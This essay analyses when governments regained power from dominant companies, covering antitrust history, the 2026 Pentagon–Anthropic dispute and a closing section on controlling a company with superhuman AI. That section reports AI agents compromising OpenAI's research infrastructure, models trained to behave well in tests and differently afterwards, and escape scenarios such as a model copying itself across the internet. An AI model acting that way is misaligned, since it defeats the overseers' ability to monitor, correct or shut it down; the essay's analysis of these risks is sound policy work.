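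Despite this reluctance, another appeals court in 2025 upheld an order making Google open its Android app store to rival stores. A breakup is harder when a company is not already divided into separate businesses. The Bell System consisted of separate local companies, whereas Chrome had never operated apart from Google.

Companies also know far more about their products than the government does. In the advertising case, Google told the court that the government's lead technical expert had admitted understanding Google's products less well than its engineers did. The government's lawyers warned that Google could adjust its algorithms in ways "too difficult to detect". If they are right, rules on conduct will be hard to enforce, but the government's limited knowledge of the products also makes a breakup hard to design.

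Outside experts can help governments check a company's technical claims. At the Microsoft trial, the company showed a video meant to prove that removing Internet Explorer slowed Windows down. Government lawyers and their expert, the computer scientist Edward Felten, spotted inconsistencies in it, and Microsoft had to admit that the footage did not all come from the same test on the same computer. Enforcing the settlement proved harder. Microsoft took so long to write usable instructions for connecting other companies' servers to Windows that the court extended parts of the settlement. These expired in May 2011, when many people were already using phones that did not run Windows.

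## Governments and frontier AI companies, 2023–2026

Antitrust cases against technology companies took years, but the American government has acted much faster against an AI company by using its powers over defense and its own purchasing. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic, the developer of Claude, three days to change its contract terms. When the company refused, he moved to exclude it from military work.

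### Reports under the Defense Production Act

In October 2023 President Joe Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial mobilisation, to make AI developers report to the government. His order relied on officials' power under the act to collect information about industry. It covered companies training a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They had to report their training plans, safety test results and measures to protect finished models from theft.

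President Biden's 2023 order on AI gave officials information about new models but no power to stop one. Critics said Congress had written the Defense Production Act, on which the order relied, to get goods produced in an emergency, not to regulate a new industry. No court ruled on the question. The Commerce Department proposed requiring developers to report quarterly in September 2024, but it had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

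### Two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic let the agencies use Claude for work it restricted elsewhere, including offensive cyber operations. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI picks targets and fires without a human decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

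That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

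Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February and made two threats, one treating Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential. He would either declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

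Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and forbade anyone doing business with the military to have "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

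### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March under two laws. Congress had assigned challenges under one of them to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two suits on 9 March, one there and one in San Francisco.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended Trump's order and Hegseth's measures on 26 March. Her injunction left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by ordinary means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation but agreed to hear the case quickly. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court, which weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military procurement during a war.

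On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The government had relied entirely on a four-page memorandum by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic presented uncontested evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government's lawyers switched to arguing that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin found that the government's real motive was to punish Anthropic for criticising it, in violation of the First Amendment. But she rejected the company's claim, based on the steel seizure case, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

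The Pentagon responded that the judgment did not affect the designation before the other court, which was a separate action under a different law, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). Three weeks later, the Pentagon won in that court, the D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk.

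| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or "subvert" a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
| Warning before the designation | Required | Not required, because the matter was urgent |
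| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the two laws. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Katsas read "manipulate" in the 2018 Act to mean operate or control skilfully, whatever the motive. Anthropic could not change an installed model, but the court answered that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon would eventually need a new version of Claude, and Anthropic trains its own limits into each one.

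The judges also disagreed about motive. Katsas argued that Anthropic's views could not have caused its exclusion, because the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding and the Pentagon had still given it a contract (Reason, *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026). But the Pentagon had also accepted the two restrictions for about two years. Only its demand and Anthropic's public refusal were new, and those are hard to separate. Lin had the better direct evidence, because Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk grew as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Katsas could reply that Hegseth, in his ultimatum, had asked Anthropic to sign and had not asked it to stay quiet.

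Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the 2018 Act for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes the same complaint on behalf of other contractors.

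On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI?

The government's main argument is about accountability. Voters choose the president, and Congress and the courts limit what the armed forces may do, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier that can withhold or limit a critical technology creates a risk for the military, even if the supplier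 never intends sabotage.

In practice, a commander cannot stop in the middle of an operation to ask whether a contract clause covers it. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call them in real time for an exception. The Pentagon also cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

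Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) concedes that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its own terms. The company argued that it knew the limits of its product, much as an aircraft maker knows the speed at which a wing fails. On surveillance, however, it feared that Claude would work too well. Officials can lawfully buy many records of where Americans go and what they spend. They have never had enough analysts to study everyone's records, but AI could study them all.

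"All lawful uses" therefore offers less protection than it appears to, especially where the law is old and the executive interprets it in secret. But a company's terms are a weak substitute for a better law, because Anthropic could drop them at any time and a competitor need not adopt them. The government's argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, but it does not justify forbidding military contractors to deal with Anthropic on unrelated business. The government's own lawyers admitted that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose such a ban.

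### Could the Pentagon do without Claude?

If the D.C. Circuit's ruling survives, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its systems, and from its contractors' work on them, because of restrictions the supplier states openly. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm.

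The government did not test whether it could compel Anthropic to supply Claude. A priority order under the Defense Production Act would probably have covered the existing model. It is much less clear that such an order could have made Anthropic train a different model or rewrite its terms.

The evidence is mixed on whether the government could manage without Anthropic. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills. NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it, according to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

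Lin took this as proof that officials did not really fear Anthropic, but a government can distrust a supplier and still need it. A government that depends on one company's model has more reason to worry about that company's restrictions.

The Pentagon had alternatives to Anthropic, and OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break. Because several companies offered frontier AI, the government could punish one without giving up the technology, but it could not have punished them all at once.

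### Shares and nationalization

The American government has also started to buy shares in technology companies. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of Intel, the chip maker, for $8.9 billion, using money it had already awarded the company in grants. It took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the directors on most matters. The Chinese state acquired only 1 percent of ByteDance's main subsidiary, but it also got a director on the board, which gave it more control over that company than the American government got over Intel.

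Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders, a democratic socialist, have both proposed public shares in AI companies. Such shares would give people a claim on profits if AI reduces what they can earn from work. If a company worth $1 trillion gave a tenth of its shares to a fund for 340 million Americans, each person's portion would be worth about $294, or $2,940 if the company's value grew tenfold. People would receive no money until the company paid dividends or the fund sold shares. The government would also profit from a company it regulates, which might make it slower to order an expensive safety measure.

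Full nationalization would go much further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would run the most advanced American AI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought private companies could not protect their models from Chinese spies, and that nobody would leave such a powerful military technology to start-ups. Public ownership could also end the race between American companies to release models before they have tested them properly.

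Seizing the companies would be enormously expensive, because the Constitution requires compensation and investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion in February 2026. The government would also need the staff, who can resign. Without people to train the next model, a seized one would soon be out of date, as the "trapped in amber" remark implies. If the government merged the companies, it would also lose the competition that let it replace Anthropic.

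The most serious objection to government ownership is that it would leave the public with less protection from the president. The president would no longer need to ask anyone for "all lawful uses", and every limit would have to come from Congress and the courts. The government can already get much of what it wants by buying from the companies, and the case for ownership is weak unless private control becomes clearly more dangerous than control by one administration.

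### Requests in place of orders

Soft nationalization, in which the state directs a company without owning it, can begin with a request. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The agency also wanted them to limit later work to a small team in contact with it, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

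On 5 December the two companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They did not announce a pause. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards so that their models would not help people develop new attacks.

The agency had made similar requests before. After disputes with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s, a panel recommended in 1981 that researchers voluntarily send it their papers before publication. The agency then had far more expertise than the researchers, but in 2026 it was learning about some weaknesses from private companies. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because other countries and laboratories may make the same discoveries (*In the age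 of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026).

China directs its developers more openly. Since August 2023 companies have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In 2025 officials discouraged technology companies from buying some Nvidia chips, to help Chinese chip makers. The state's planning agency promised in November 2026 to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for an AI system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). A Chinese developer has little chance of defeating a government instruction in court the way Anthropic did in San Francisco. But private companies still build most of China's best models, so Beijing also depends on their engineers.

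### Amodei's plan and the new Congress

Some AI companies are asking for regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block a dangerous training run. A company that had built a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

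David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The charge is that established companies want rules their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. If an assessment costs $20 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it, while one with $50 million spends 40 percent. Amodei's plan is less open to this charge than most, because it covers only frontier developers. Its waiting period would hurt the leading company most. If a company finished a much stronger model on 1 January and had to wait 90 days, a competitor two months behind could catch up.

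An earlier draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico published in October, gives the critics better evidence. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and federal law would override some state laws. Safety advocates objected, and Anthropic agreed to rewrite the part about state laws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Companies that help write their own regulation can weaken it as well as make it expensive for others.

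Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation has become much more likely. But Trump can veto bills, so a law will probably need his consent or many Republican votes.

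## Which political conditions made reassertion possible

A legislative majority did not always decide these contests. Fox had a majority in the Commons in 1783 but failed to take over the East India Company. In 1832 the Second Bank's supporters had majorities in both houses of Congress but could not save the Bank.

The table covers nineteen attempts. In the first eleven, the state took the power it wanted or at least removed it from the people who held it. In the last eight, it failed or got much less than it wanted. The table leaves out the cases against Google, Meta and Anthropic because courts are still hearing appeals. The years run from the first serious attempt to the result.

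| Case | Force and courts | Legal hold | Could the service continue? | For and against | Opening | Years | What owners received | Did power return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| East India Company, 1773–1858 | Crown at home; Company army in India | Expiring charter, statutes | Yes, same officials | Provincial merchants for; directors against | Debts, then rebellion | 85 | Dividend, then a buyout | No |
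| Second Bank, 1829–36 | Federal government | Expiring charter | No, nobody restrained other banks | State banks for; Congress against | Renewal bill | 6 | Kept the bank under a state charter | No |
| Standard Oil, 1890–1911 | Federal and state governments | Sherman Act, state law | Yes, same managers | Small refiners and drillers for | Kansas price slump | 21 | Shares in every piece | No, though Exxon and Mobil merged in 1999 |
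| US railroads, 1917 | Federal government | Statute of 1916 | Yes, same managers | Owners accepted | War | Under 1 | Average past income | Yes, in 1920, as planned |
| Mexican oil, 1917–38 | Mexico | Constitution | Mostly, local workers | Unions for; companies and Britain against | Strike | 21 | Part of their claims | No |
| IG Farben, 1945–52 | Allied armies | Military law | Yes, separate regional works | Allies for, but each guarded its zone | Defeat | 6 | Shares in successors | No |
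| Zaibatsu families, 1945–47 | US army | Occupation orders | Yes, salaried managers | Americans for; Japanese leaders against | Defeat | 2 | Cash, which inflation destroyed | Partly, without the families in control |
| Aramco, 1972–80 | Saudi Arabia | Sovereignty over the fields | Yes, old owners as contractors | Other producers and new buyers for | Oil shortage | 8 | Updated book value | No |
| Bell, 1974–84 | Federal government | Sherman Act | Yes, existing local companies | MCI for; Defense Department against | None sudden | 9 | Shares in every piece | Partly, through mergers |
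| Yukos, 2003–07 | Kremlin | Tax claims | Yes, Rosneft | State oil companies for | None sudden | 4 | Nothing so far | No |
| Ant and Alibaba, 2020–23 | Communist Party | Licences, antitrust | Yes, same companies | Merchants and rival sites for | Ma's speech | 2 | Kept their shares | No, though pressure eased |
| Fox's India Bill, 1783 | Crown | Statute | Yes, same officials | Commons for; king and Lords against | Company's debts | Under 1 | – | Company kept it |
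| US Steel, 1911–20 | Federal government | Sherman Act | Doubtful, said the court | Competitors against | None sudden | 8 | – | Company kept it |
| Iranian oil, 1951–54 | Iran, until a foreign-backed coup | Nationalization law | No, almost no buyers | Parliament for; oil companies united against | Dispute over profits | 3 | 40 percent of a new consortium | Mostly, in 1954 |
| Bell, 1949–56 | Federal government | Sherman Act | Doubtful, said the military | Defense Department against | None sudden | 7 | – | Company kept most of it |
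| Japan's 325 companies, 1947–49 | US army | Deconcentration Law | Doubtful, said Washington | Reformers for; Washington turned against | Defeat | 2 | – | Most companies kept it |
| US steel mills, 1952 | Federal government | None | Yes, same managers | President for; Congress silent | Strike in wartime | Under 1 | – | Yes, within two months |
| IBM, 1969–82 | Federal government | Sherman Act | Yes, other computer makers | Rivals for | None sudden | 13 | – | Company kept it |
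| Microsoft, 1998–2002 | Federal government | Sherman Act | Doubtful, no hearing on a breakup | Netscape and Sun for | None sudden | 4 | – | Company kept most of it |

### US Steel and IBM

J. P. Morgan's bank formed US Steel in 1901 from Andrew Carnegie's company and many of its rivals. US Steel made about two-thirds of the country's steel at first, and roughly half by October 1911, when the government sued to break it up. The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. United States Steel Corp* (1920) records that lawyers argued the case in March 1917 and again in October 1919. Between the two arguments, the Justice Department asked for a postponement because the companies formed by a breakup would have needed capital that the Treasury wanted for the war.

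US Steel won in the U.S. Supreme Court by four votes to three, with two justices not taking part. The majority held that the company was much stronger than any one competitor but no stronger than all of them together, and that size alone was not an offence. The majority also gave great weight to testimony from competitors and hundreds of customers that competition was free.

US Steel's competitors had a reason to be friendly to it. Its chairman, Elbert Gary, had for several years invited them to dinners where they agreed to hold prices steady, and small steelmakers do well when the largest one doesn't undercut them. Standard Oil's rivals, by contrast, had supplied prosecutors with money and witnesses.

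The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969, on the last working day of Lyndon Johnson's presidency, for monopolizing general-purpose computers. The trial did not open until 1975 and took about 700 days. On 8 January 1982 William Baxter dropped the suit as "without merit". By then, smaller machines were eroding IBM's position, and its new personal computer ran on an operating system from Microsoft. Soon after the suit began, IBM had started selling software separately from its machines, which helped other software companies, though historians disagree about how much the suit influenced that decision.

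Baxter settled with AT&T on the same day he dropped the case against IBM. The president, the statute and the official were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain why AT&T lost its local exchanges and IBM lost nothing. AT&T already consisted of separate companies and owned wires that its competitors had to use, whereas IBM's competitors could sell a customer a whole computer without IBM's help.

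### The attempts nobody remembers

People remember the East India Company and Standard Oil because the state won. A list made up only of victories can make almost any circumstance look important. Suppose ten governments defeated powerful companies, all during a crisis. The crisis would seem essential if the list left out forty other governments that also acted in a crisis and failed.

The eight failures in the table only partly correct for this, since they are well known too. The table leaves out bills that died in committee and companies that no government dared to challenge. Kobrin's count of expropriations also leaves out governments that considered a seizure but decided against it.

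John Stuart Mill described a better test in *A System of Logic* (1843), which is to compare two cases that differ only in one circumstance and in the result. Mill thought politics never supplied such a pair, but some come fairly close: the suits against AT&T and IBM that both ended on 8 January 1982, the two Bell cases, and Fox's India Bill and Pitt's act of the following year. These pairs deserve more weight than comparisons between less similar cases, such as Yukos and the Second Bank.

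### Force, and who could say no

Military strength does little to explain why a government regained power over some domestic companies and not others. The American government could have sent soldiers to IBM as easily as it sent them to Montgomery Ward. Force mattered more when the owners were foreign. Mexico was far weaker than the United States when it expropriated Standard Oil's holdings in 1938, but Roosevelt was unwilling to go to war over them. Iran's government fell after Britain and the United States decided to remove it. A host state therefore did not need the stronger army if the companies' home governments were unwilling to use theirs.

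Control of the courts made reassertion much faster. In the German, Japanese, Russian and Chinese successes, no independent court or legislature could intervene, and the process took two to six years. It took six to 85 years in the cases of the East India Company, the Second Bank, Standard Oil and Bell.

In seven of the eight failures, another public authority on the same side stopped the attempt or would not carry it through. The king and the Lords defeated Fox's East India Bill. Judges protected US Steel, the steel mills and Microsoft. The Justice Department dropped its case against IBM and, under military pressure, most of its first case against Bell. Washington abandoned its own programme in Japan. The pattern is partly true by definition, since under the rule of law some official or judge has to say no for an attempt to fail.

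But successful governments were also divided. Congress voted to renew the Second Bank's charter, and the Defense Department opposed the second Bell suit, but both failed because neither had the final decision. Jackson only had to prevent a renewal, and in 1981 Baxter had the authority to decide whether to continue the Bell suit.

### Dependence on private investment

The political scientist Charles Lindblom thought businesses constrained democratic governments even when no company lobbied them. *Lindblom on The Market As Prison* (Farrelly, 2007) summarises his argument that many reforms bring automatic punishment, because businesses respond to them in ways that cause unemployment or sluggish growth. Political scientists call this influence structural power.

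In a 1977 essay, republished in Jacobin as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, the sociologist Fred Block explained how private investors can deter reform without organising. Officials need a healthy economy for tax revenue and public support, but private investors decide how much to invest. If a reform makes them nervous, each one cuts back for its own reasons, and the government loses popularity. If private investment is a fifth of national output and companies cut it by 10 percent, output falls by 2 percent before any further effects.

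The same arithmetic shows why a state can often act against one company. If a company that makes 1 percent of the country's private investment cuts that investment in half, output falls by only 0.1 percent. The danger is that other investors will think they are next. Paying owners and respecting shareholders' property reduce that fear. When Standard Oil and Bell were broken up, their owners received shares in every piece. China gave investors less assurance, and its leaders softened their campaign as investment fell.

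Deliberate punishment can backfire, as Nicholas Biddle's credit squeeze did, because the public can see who ordered it.

Block argued that investors lose their veto in wars, depressions and postwar reconstruction, when governments control the movement of capital or investment is already low, and regain it as the economy recovers. The railroad seizure and the reverse course in Japan fit this theory, but it does not explain why Standard Oil lost in peacetime.

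The political scientist Pepper Culpepper similarly complains in *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (2015) that the older theory struggled to explain how often business loses. His *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (2016) treats states and companies as dependent on each other. Large banks can damage the American economy, for example, but the biggest American banks earn most of their money there and need the government's tolerance. This dependence also varies between companies. Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) describes how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while courting German carmakers, whose factories the Hungarian economy relied on.

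This version fits the table better, but it is harder to refute, because one can usually decide afterwards that a losing company was not essential. The best evidence for Lindblom would be reforms that no government attempted, and a list of attempts necessarily leaves those out.

### Public attention

Culpepper argues that whether business wins depends on public attention. For *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers, a subject most voters ignore. Managers largely wrote these rules because legislators deferred to their expertise. His chapter *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) concludes that business loses influence as the public comes to care about an issue.

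A scandal can turn a quiet issue into a public one. In Grossmann's interview *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy* (2026), Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee describe a 2010 Senate hearing at which Carl Levin read out emails in which employees of the investment bank Goldman Sachs disparaged a mortgage investment the bank was selling to its clients. By Culpepper's account, Republican resistance to the Dodd–Frank financial reform crumbled within days because nobody wanted to defend Goldman on television. For a scandal to lead to reform, someone must also have a proposal ready, as Levin did.

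Lee reports that in experiments in six countries, reading real news articles about a corporate scandal made people more favourable to regulation. Adding the stories of individual victims made little difference. The experiments measured attitudes and did not test whether laws changed. However, Prospect reports that revelations about ExxonMobil and climate change had little effect in the United States because most Americans were already certain of their views.

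Officials and AT&T largely settled the first Bell case in private, which makes it a good example of quiet politics. But no great public outcry preceded the second Bell suit, so public attention cannot fully explain how states regained power. Attention also sometimes helps the company, as it helped Montgomery Ward in 1944.

Crises were only a little more common in the successes than in the failures. By a generous count, seven of the eleven successes began with a war, revolt, strike or economic shock, but so did four of the eight failures. Crises do seem to shorten the process, as the oil shortage did for Saudi Arabia's purchase of Aramco.

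The gains may not last. In Kempf's interview *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (2026), Culpepper says he expects governments to over-regulate after a scandal and then retreat. Congress loosened Dodd–Frank in 2018 for a group of banks that included Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023. Transfers of ownership have lasted longer than rules, perhaps because a company can weaken a rule one exemption at a time.

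### Rivals and the Medici circle

In *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017), the economist Luigi Zingales argues that economic and political power reinforce each other. He calls this the "Medici vicious circle", after the banking family that ruled Florence. Market power gives a company money to spend on politics and more reason to spend it, because the company has more to lose from a hostile government. Favourable laws then increase its market power.

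Zingales's main example is the East India Company. When Parliament chartered a competitor, the Company's stockholders bought enough of the competitor's shares to force a merger, and a £3.2 million loan to the Treasury helped to restore the monopoly. He says that a privilege granted for 15 years lasted 233 this way. That overstates the continuity, because seventeenth-century kings also licensed competitors, but the Company did repeatedly pay to extend its privilege.

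A failing company can lose political influence just when it most needs help. Zingales points out that a company can influence officials by seeming likely to offer them jobs later, which works only if they expect it to survive. During the 2008 financial crisis, Citigroup's offers were not very credible, while JPMorgan's were. This pattern fits the East India Company in 1858 and the zaibatsu in 1945, but not the Second Bank, Yukos or Alibaba, which were all near their peak.

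Rival businesses can help a state counter a corporation's political influence, because they have money and lobbyists of their own. They sided with the state in seven of the eleven successes, counting the Russian state oil companies, and in two of the eight failures. The oil companies stayed united in Iran and won, but they split in Libya and lost. Rivals mattered most where a government had to persuade judges or legislators, and the Allied generals did not need them. Even with rivals' support, the US government's case against IBM failed, and it did not win a breakup of Microsoft.

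Zingales adds that a state can take over a company's market power with little economic loss if the company gained that power by being first or by luck, but not if it gained it through technology or skill. Oil concessions, government deposits and local telephone wires keep most of their value under new control. Judges were much less willing to divide Windows. IG Farben is an exception because its strength was research, but its laboratories already belonged to separate regional works.

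The old owners informally recovered what they had lost less often than a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson might suggest. In the model, which Akimitsu (2026) cites in *Artificial Intelligence*, elites do this after a reform of formal institutions. Among the eleven successes, power returned in full only to the railroads, as Congress had intended, and in part only to the Japanese groups and the Bell companies.

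### Ranking the conditions

The most common condition was that no one with more force than the state backed the owners. This held in all eleven successes and in every failure except Iran, so it was probably necessary but did little to make success likely.

Successes differed most from failures in whether the government could keep the service going. It could in ten of the eleven successes, all but the Second Bank, and in only three of the eight failures. Governments seldom did the work themselves. They kept the existing staff, divided a company along lines it already had, or hired the former owners. Several attempts failed merely because people doubted the service would continue, whether or not the doubt was justified.

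Business allies were the next most important condition, but mainly in countries with independent courts and legislatures. Crises and public attention did more to speed success than to decide it. Owners received or kept something valuable in ten of the eleven successes, but payment is impossible to rank because most of the failures ended before anyone had to agree on a price. Payment probably reduced resistance, as the East India Company's dividend did.

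These rankings are fragile. If the eleven successes and eight failures were assigned to the cases at random, continuity of service would line up with success at least this well about one time in 42. But that figure depends on debatable judgments. One could argue that Saudi Arabia could not yet replace Aramco's former owners, because they still did much of the work. One could also dismiss the military's warning in the 1950s, because AT&T had written it, and conclude that telephone service would have continued. With those two answers changed, random assignment would produce a match at least as good as the observed one about one time in six.

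Even that is optimistic, because the calculation treats the cases as independent. Bell appears twice, three cases came from the same war, and governments learned from one another's successes. The people who judge whether a service could have continued also know how each case ended, which may bias their judgment. Nineteen cases are enough to show that a condition was not always necessary, as the Second Bank does for continuity of service, but not to estimate how much any condition improves a government's chances.

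## Would those conditions hold against a company with superhuman AI?

The companies in the nineteen attempts all needed large numbers of people, such as soldiers in Bengal, refinery workers at Abadan and telephone operators across America. When a state won, it could keep the service going largely because most of those people kept working. A company with superhuman AI would need far fewer employees, and it might have better lawyers, lobbyists and hackers than its government. No company is in that position yet, so applying the conditions to one involves a lot of guesswork.

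### Force and territory

A company would struggle to hide the site where it trains a frontier model. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimated that the largest training run possible by 2030 would need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A government could stop the run by cutting a power line. The company would also struggle to replace lost chips. Akimitsu finds that one firm does close to 90 percent of the advanced packaging that AI chips require, and that a single company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips.

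These advantages belong mainly to the governments of a few countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) distinguishes states that have frontier laboratories on their territory from states that only depend on them. A country that rents its AI over the internet is in a weaker position than Libya was in 1970, because Libya had the oil wells on its own territory.

Even a home government could find a finished model hard to confiscate. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly available models at about one terabyte, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in under 15 minutes. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run the model afterwards. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy, since ordinary training spreads copies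 across many machines. Officials who seized a data centre therefore could not be sure that the company no longer had the model.

A hidden copy running on a few chips would be much less powerful than a data centre running millions of copies, so the company would have to rent or steal computers before it could do much. AI agents have already shown some ability to break into computers. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down its training service, so people could still stop the agents by switching something off.

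Superhuman AI could also help a company make weapons. Drones and missiles need factories, which take time to build and are hard to conceal. Cyberattacks need only computers, so they would probably come first. A company that could disable a country's payment systems or military communications might deter a seizure even though it would lose a fight on the ground. Barnett cites a RAND report on stopping a dangerous model that had copied itself across the internet. The options included shutting down the internet and setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude, and even these might fail.

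But a company's leaders and staff have to live under some government, and *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an online essay, argues that they could evade it only if AI advanced very fast. This is a good reason to expect the home government to keep control of force, at least while the AI needs large data centres and people to direct it.

### Running a seized model

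The state's ability to keep the service going separated the successes from the failures better than any other condition. AI would make this easier in one respect. After the First World War, Winthrop could not make Bayer's drugs without the German supervisors. A superhuman model would contain most of its supervisors' knowledge, and could run the data centre and train its successor even after every engineer had resigned. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding the weights no longer depends on the supplier's policies, finances or staff.

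The government would still have to trust the model. The company could have trained it to behave well in tests and differently afterwards, and nobody can yet examine a model's weights thoroughly enough to rule this out. The people best able to check would be those who had just lost the company. Governments have few experts of their own, because most AI work has moved out of public institutions. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, reports that in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked.

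A government could switch to another model. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were still some months behind the best in late 2026, although Grogan thinks they have already caught up. A lag of some months hardly matters to a tax office, but it could be decisive in a dispute with a company whose AI was finding flaws in the government's computers.

The longer a government uses one supplier, the harder it is to leave. The Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove Claude after about two years of use. If armies, hospitals and courts had relied on one company's model for most of their work for a decade, they might not be able to function while they replaced it. The company could then stop supplying new versions and wait, much as the oil companies waited for Iran to give in.

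### Whom the workers obey

Many past seizures depended on managers and workers who accepted the state's orders. American railroad managers worked for William McAdoo, and Junkers' engineers built aircraft for Göring's ministry. Workers could also resist, as coal miners did in 1943 when they walked out on their government managers. If AI does the work, whether it obeys the state or the company will depend on how its developers trained it.

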